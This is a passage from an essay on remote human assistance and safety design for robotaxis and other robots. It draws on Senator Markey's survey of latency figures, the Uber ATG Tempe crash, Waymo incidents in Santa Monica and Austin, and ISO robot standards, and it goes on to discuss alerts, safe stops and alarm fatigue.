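| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Waymo | 150 for US assistants, 250 for those abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

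The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. In the robot example, the robot would hit the person at about 1 metre per second even with no link delay if the operator had an average response time, because most of the delay comes from the operator's response.

Few published figures show how long that human part takes. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the link. Motional evaluates its staff partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, but its letter gives no times. Markey's office announced that he planned a bill with standards for link delay. A rule requiring companies to report the whole time from request to answer, including the slowest cases, would be more informative.

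#### What can a remote person still handle?

A remote person can handle failures that don't get worse while the machine waits. If the same robot detects a blocked aisle 15 metres ahead, it can keep moving at full speed for more than 9 seconds before it has to brake, then wait as long as the operator needs. An operator who takes 5 seconds can answer before the robot has to brake if it sends its request from at least 8.5 metres away. A robot that has lost track of its position, or can't open a door, can also stop and wait.

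In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near a school. The child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph a car covers about 23 metres in 3 seconds, so the assistant could not be relied on to prevent the collision. Waymo wrote that it does not design remote requests for real-time collision avoidance.

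The other incident, in Austin, Texas, went wrong even though the person had time. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office reasonably treats Austin as evidence against that assurance. It also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw out-of-date pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan, not at Waymo's centres in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026), updated in April, listed both cases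 as still open.

The Austin case adds a condition to the first lesson, which is that the default has to cover a wrong answer as well as a missing one. A machine with good evidence of its own should not disregard that evidence because one person clicked "No".

### Signal doubt while there is still time to act on it

Uber's software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg several times in about four seconds, and no change triggered an alert. One change means little, since a distant shape at night is hard to identify. Repeated changes on an object near the car's path suggest that the software's predictions are unreliable, and designers could use a count of them to trigger an alert.

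An alert set to sound the second time ATG's system changed its classification of Herzberg would have sounded 4.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 263 feet away. If the operator had taken 3 seconds to respond, as she did earlier in the trip, and then braked fully, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39. An attentive operator could have stopped with ordinary braking.

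Before its software could count an object's changes of class, ATG would have had to stop it from treating a reclassified object as new. Keeping one identity for an object through those changes therefore helps with alerts as well as path prediction. Other robots have different signs of uncertainty, such as two sensors that disagree, a position estimate that jumps, or a grip force that drifts.

The drawback of the rule is extra alerts, which designers can count in recorded data before using the rule on the road. Running it on a sample of ATG's recorded drives would have shown how many times per hour it fired and how many seconds earlier it did so than the existing alert.

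Waymo's cars contact remote assistants in ambiguous situations, even when the software could confidently proceed. Waymo calls this a helpful redundancy. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, so an unnecessary question causes little disruption.

### Show what the machine is holding back

Nothing in the car told the operator when the one-second hold began. A short, distinctive sound would have corrected that.

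A sound that means "the car is not braking" would probably have come too late to save Herzberg. But it could help an attentive operator who has seen a pedestrian and is waiting for the car to brake, because the operator would know to stop waiting.

Remote assistants at some companies get more information than Uber's operator did. Zoox wrote that its staff can see what the software detects and what it intends to do. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request for help, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. This works well when the assistant is at a desk and the car is stopped, but a person beside a moving machine may have to look away from the hazard to read a plan. A sound or a light in the line of sight is safer for that person.

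Factory robots have long shown their mode. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, each position of a robot's mode selector should be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode, such as manual or automatic. This helps prevent some kinds of mode confusion, but it would not have helped in Tempe, because the car was in the same mode for the last 19 minutes and the suppression happened within that mode. A designer who relies on a mode label has to check whether the machine's behaviour can change while the label stays the same.

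Designers can test such a signal by running staged hazards with and without it, measuring how much earlier operators act on real hazards and how often they intervene when the hazard turns out to be false. If the signal only increases false interventions, it isn't worth including.

### Replace everything the old safeguard did

ATG removed three safeguards and replaced part of each:

| Removed | What it offered | What ATG had instead |
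|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning | A warning 2.5 seconds before impact, in Volvo's simulation | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Braking to avoid a collision or soften it | Braking only when the software could still avoid the collision within its limits |
| The second operator | Recording events, another pair of eyes, and company that discouraged phone use | A tablet for recording events |

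In each row, the replacement looks adequate if the old safeguard is described too briefly. "We have our own braking" and "the tablet handles tagging" were both true but incomplete. Designers should list everything the old safeguard did, including things nobody designed it to do, and write down what now does each of them. If any of them has no replacement, the machine should run more slowly or on a closed course until it has one.

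Testing a replacement before switching off the old safeguard can delay a project for months, and designers may be tempted to skip it when the old safeguard interferes with the new system, as Volvo's radar did. The best test is the one the old safeguard had to pass. If Volvo's braking avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle on a test track, the car with that braking switched off should be tested with the same dummy at the same speed, with nobody touching the pedals.

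Factory safety engineers face the same question whenever a robot has to work with a guard open or a sensor off. The table of contents of ISO 10218-2 lists separate clauses on overriding protective devices and on muting, the automatic suspension of a safeguard for part of a cycle. ATG's shutdown of City Safety resembled muting, but it lasted the entire trip.

### Test what operators believe the machine will do

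The NTSB's published reports don't show what the operator expected the car to do in an emergency, and ATG apparently had no routine way to find out. A written test on policies is a poor way to check, since an operator can remember a rule and still expect the car to behave differently when at the wheel.

A better test would take a few minutes. A supervisor would show the operator a recording of a pedestrian crossing mid-block, pause it 3 seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian, and ask what the car will do next, when, and how hard it will brake. The supervisor would then compare the answer with what the software does. In March 2018, an operator who answered that the car would brake hard at the last moment would have been wrong, and the supervisor could have corrected her on the spot.

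The test has to be repeated whenever a software release changes the machine's behaviour, because the old answers may no longer be correct. Each repeat takes operators off the road and requires new recordings, since people will learn the old ones. The results can also reveal design problems. If most operators get the same behaviour wrong, it is probably better to change the machine than to add another training slide.

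Waymo already trains its remote assistants on playbacks of recorded events, certifies them separately for each type of request, and recertifies them every six months. In its letter, Waymo does not say whether the tests cover what the car will do with a wrong answer. This could matter because an assistant who believes the software will reject bad advice has less reason to check a reply, while the software may be relying on that reply to resolve its uncertainty. Nobody has shown that this happened in Austin, but designers could test for it.

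Philip Koopman, a long-standing critic of the industry's safety claims, argues for judging a robotaxi and its remote assistant together. In Koopman (2026), *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls the assistants "remote drivers", a label Waymo rejects, and asks whether the combination is acceptably safe. Whatever the assistants are called, testing the software with perfect advice and the assistants with perfect software would miss failures that happen only when both make mistakes.

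### Where a car is a poor guide to other robots

A wheeled car can nearly always brake, and once it has stopped it stays upright. Some robots can't stop so simply.

A robot arm that holds a heavy part may drop it if a stop cuts power to the gripper. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a "normal stop" function. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, this function should bring the robot to rest safely, for example without releasing the load. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) lists it beside the emergency stop, which a person triggers, and the protective stop, which a safeguard triggers. Part 1 also has clauses on holding position and on loss of power.

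A walking robot is harder to stop safely because it needs power to balance. Cutting the motors in mid-stride could drop it onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It may have to finish its step, put both feet down and perhaps kneel. If that takes 1.5 seconds and the robot slows evenly from 1.5 metres per second, it covers about 1.1 metres, twice as far as the wheeled robot in the example. It would still stop short of a person 2 metres away, but only if the robot itself triggers the stop.

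Standards for such machines are unfinished. According to a proposal from BSI, the British standards body, the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and those for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists falls and the movements a robot makes to recover its balance among the hazards that fit neither set of rules.

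ISO lists a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. Like ISO 10218, it covers only workplaces closed to the public, so neither standard would have applied to a machine on North Mill Avenue.

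Until then, a designer can define a safe state for each situation the robot gets into, such as standing, mid-step, on stairs or carrying a box. The designer can test these states by triggering the stop at random moments in each situation and recording where the robot and its load end up. A robot that takes longer to stop has to move more slowly or keep further away from people, which takes more floor space.

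#### One person, many machines

Uber's operator was responsible for one car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The software assigns each request to a free assistant, who answers it and is then available for another. The assistants don't watch the cars.

This removes much of the task that went wrong in Tempe, since nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. The work still requires attention, and several companies have adopted rules that ATG could have used. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks video streaming at its workstations, and Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. Companies differ more in how they manage fatigue. May Mobility's assistants get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

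Another risk of sharing assistants is that many robots may need help at once. A flooded street or a failed network could produce hundreds of requests in a minute, and assistants who normally answer in seconds would take much longer. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, and will bring in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Designers can test for this problem by replaying a bad day's requests at several times the normal rate. If longer waits make the robots less safe, the design leaves to people something the robots should do themselves.

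### Won't operators learn to ignore early alerts?

The main objection to this caution is that most early alerts and precautionary stops will be false alarms, and people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. ATG adopted its one-second hold because of a related worry.

Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a robot needs its operator's help to avoid harm once in 500 hours, and an early-doubt alert sounds twice an hour. Only one alert in 1,000 matters, and an operator who ignores them all will be right 99.9 percent of the time, so a loud alarm for every doubt would fail. If the designer raises the threshold until the alert sounds once every 10 hours, up to one in 50 matters, but the alert comes later or misses some hazards.

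However, a robot can also respond to uncertainty without involving a person. If the robot in the example slows from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second for 3 seconds whenever its software has low confidence, it loses 1.5 seconds each time. At ten slowdowns an hour, it would lose 15 seconds, or 0.4 percent of its working time. Because nobody has to respond, repeated slowdowns don't weaken anyone's response over time.

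Slowing also gives the person a better chance. At 0.75 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.14 metres to stop once it brakes. A remote operator with the average response of 1.14 seconds would stop it after 1.22 metres, well short of the person 2 metres away. An operator who took 2.72 seconds would still be too late, so the robot must also be able to stop itself.

The loud alarm can then sound only rarely. ISO's new normal stop follows similar reasoning, that people with a milder option are less likely to overuse the serious one. According to IBF Solutions, ISO intended the normal stop partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

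Real alarm rates would be better evidence than invented ones, but few are public, and ATG's are not. Waymo wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant answers. By a strict standard, most of these requests are unnecessary, but Waymo still finds them worth sending. This is some evidence that a system can tolerate many false alerts when each one takes a few seconds of a person's time and the car doesn't depend on the answer.

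None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how often its cars do. They drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles each hour for every assistant on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the assistants could handle at most about one every 3 miles, and the true rate may be far lower.

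Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now, which it credits to better lane changes and avoidance. This suggests that software can remove most of a category of requests. But these figures are shares of all interactions, not rates, so the drop could also reflect an increase in other requests.

To measure whether its operators have begun to ignore alerts, a company can mix in staged requests with known answers and track accuracy and response time over months. If either gets worse as alerts become more frequent, the operators are getting too many alerts.

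The objection is hardest to answer where slowing down is risky, as with a car at 45 mph that has traffic close behind, or a walking robot carrying a load on stairs. There the designer can't gain safety so easily by accepting a second of delay. The machine needs better detection before it can work at that speed or in that place, and an operator's attention is a poor substitute.
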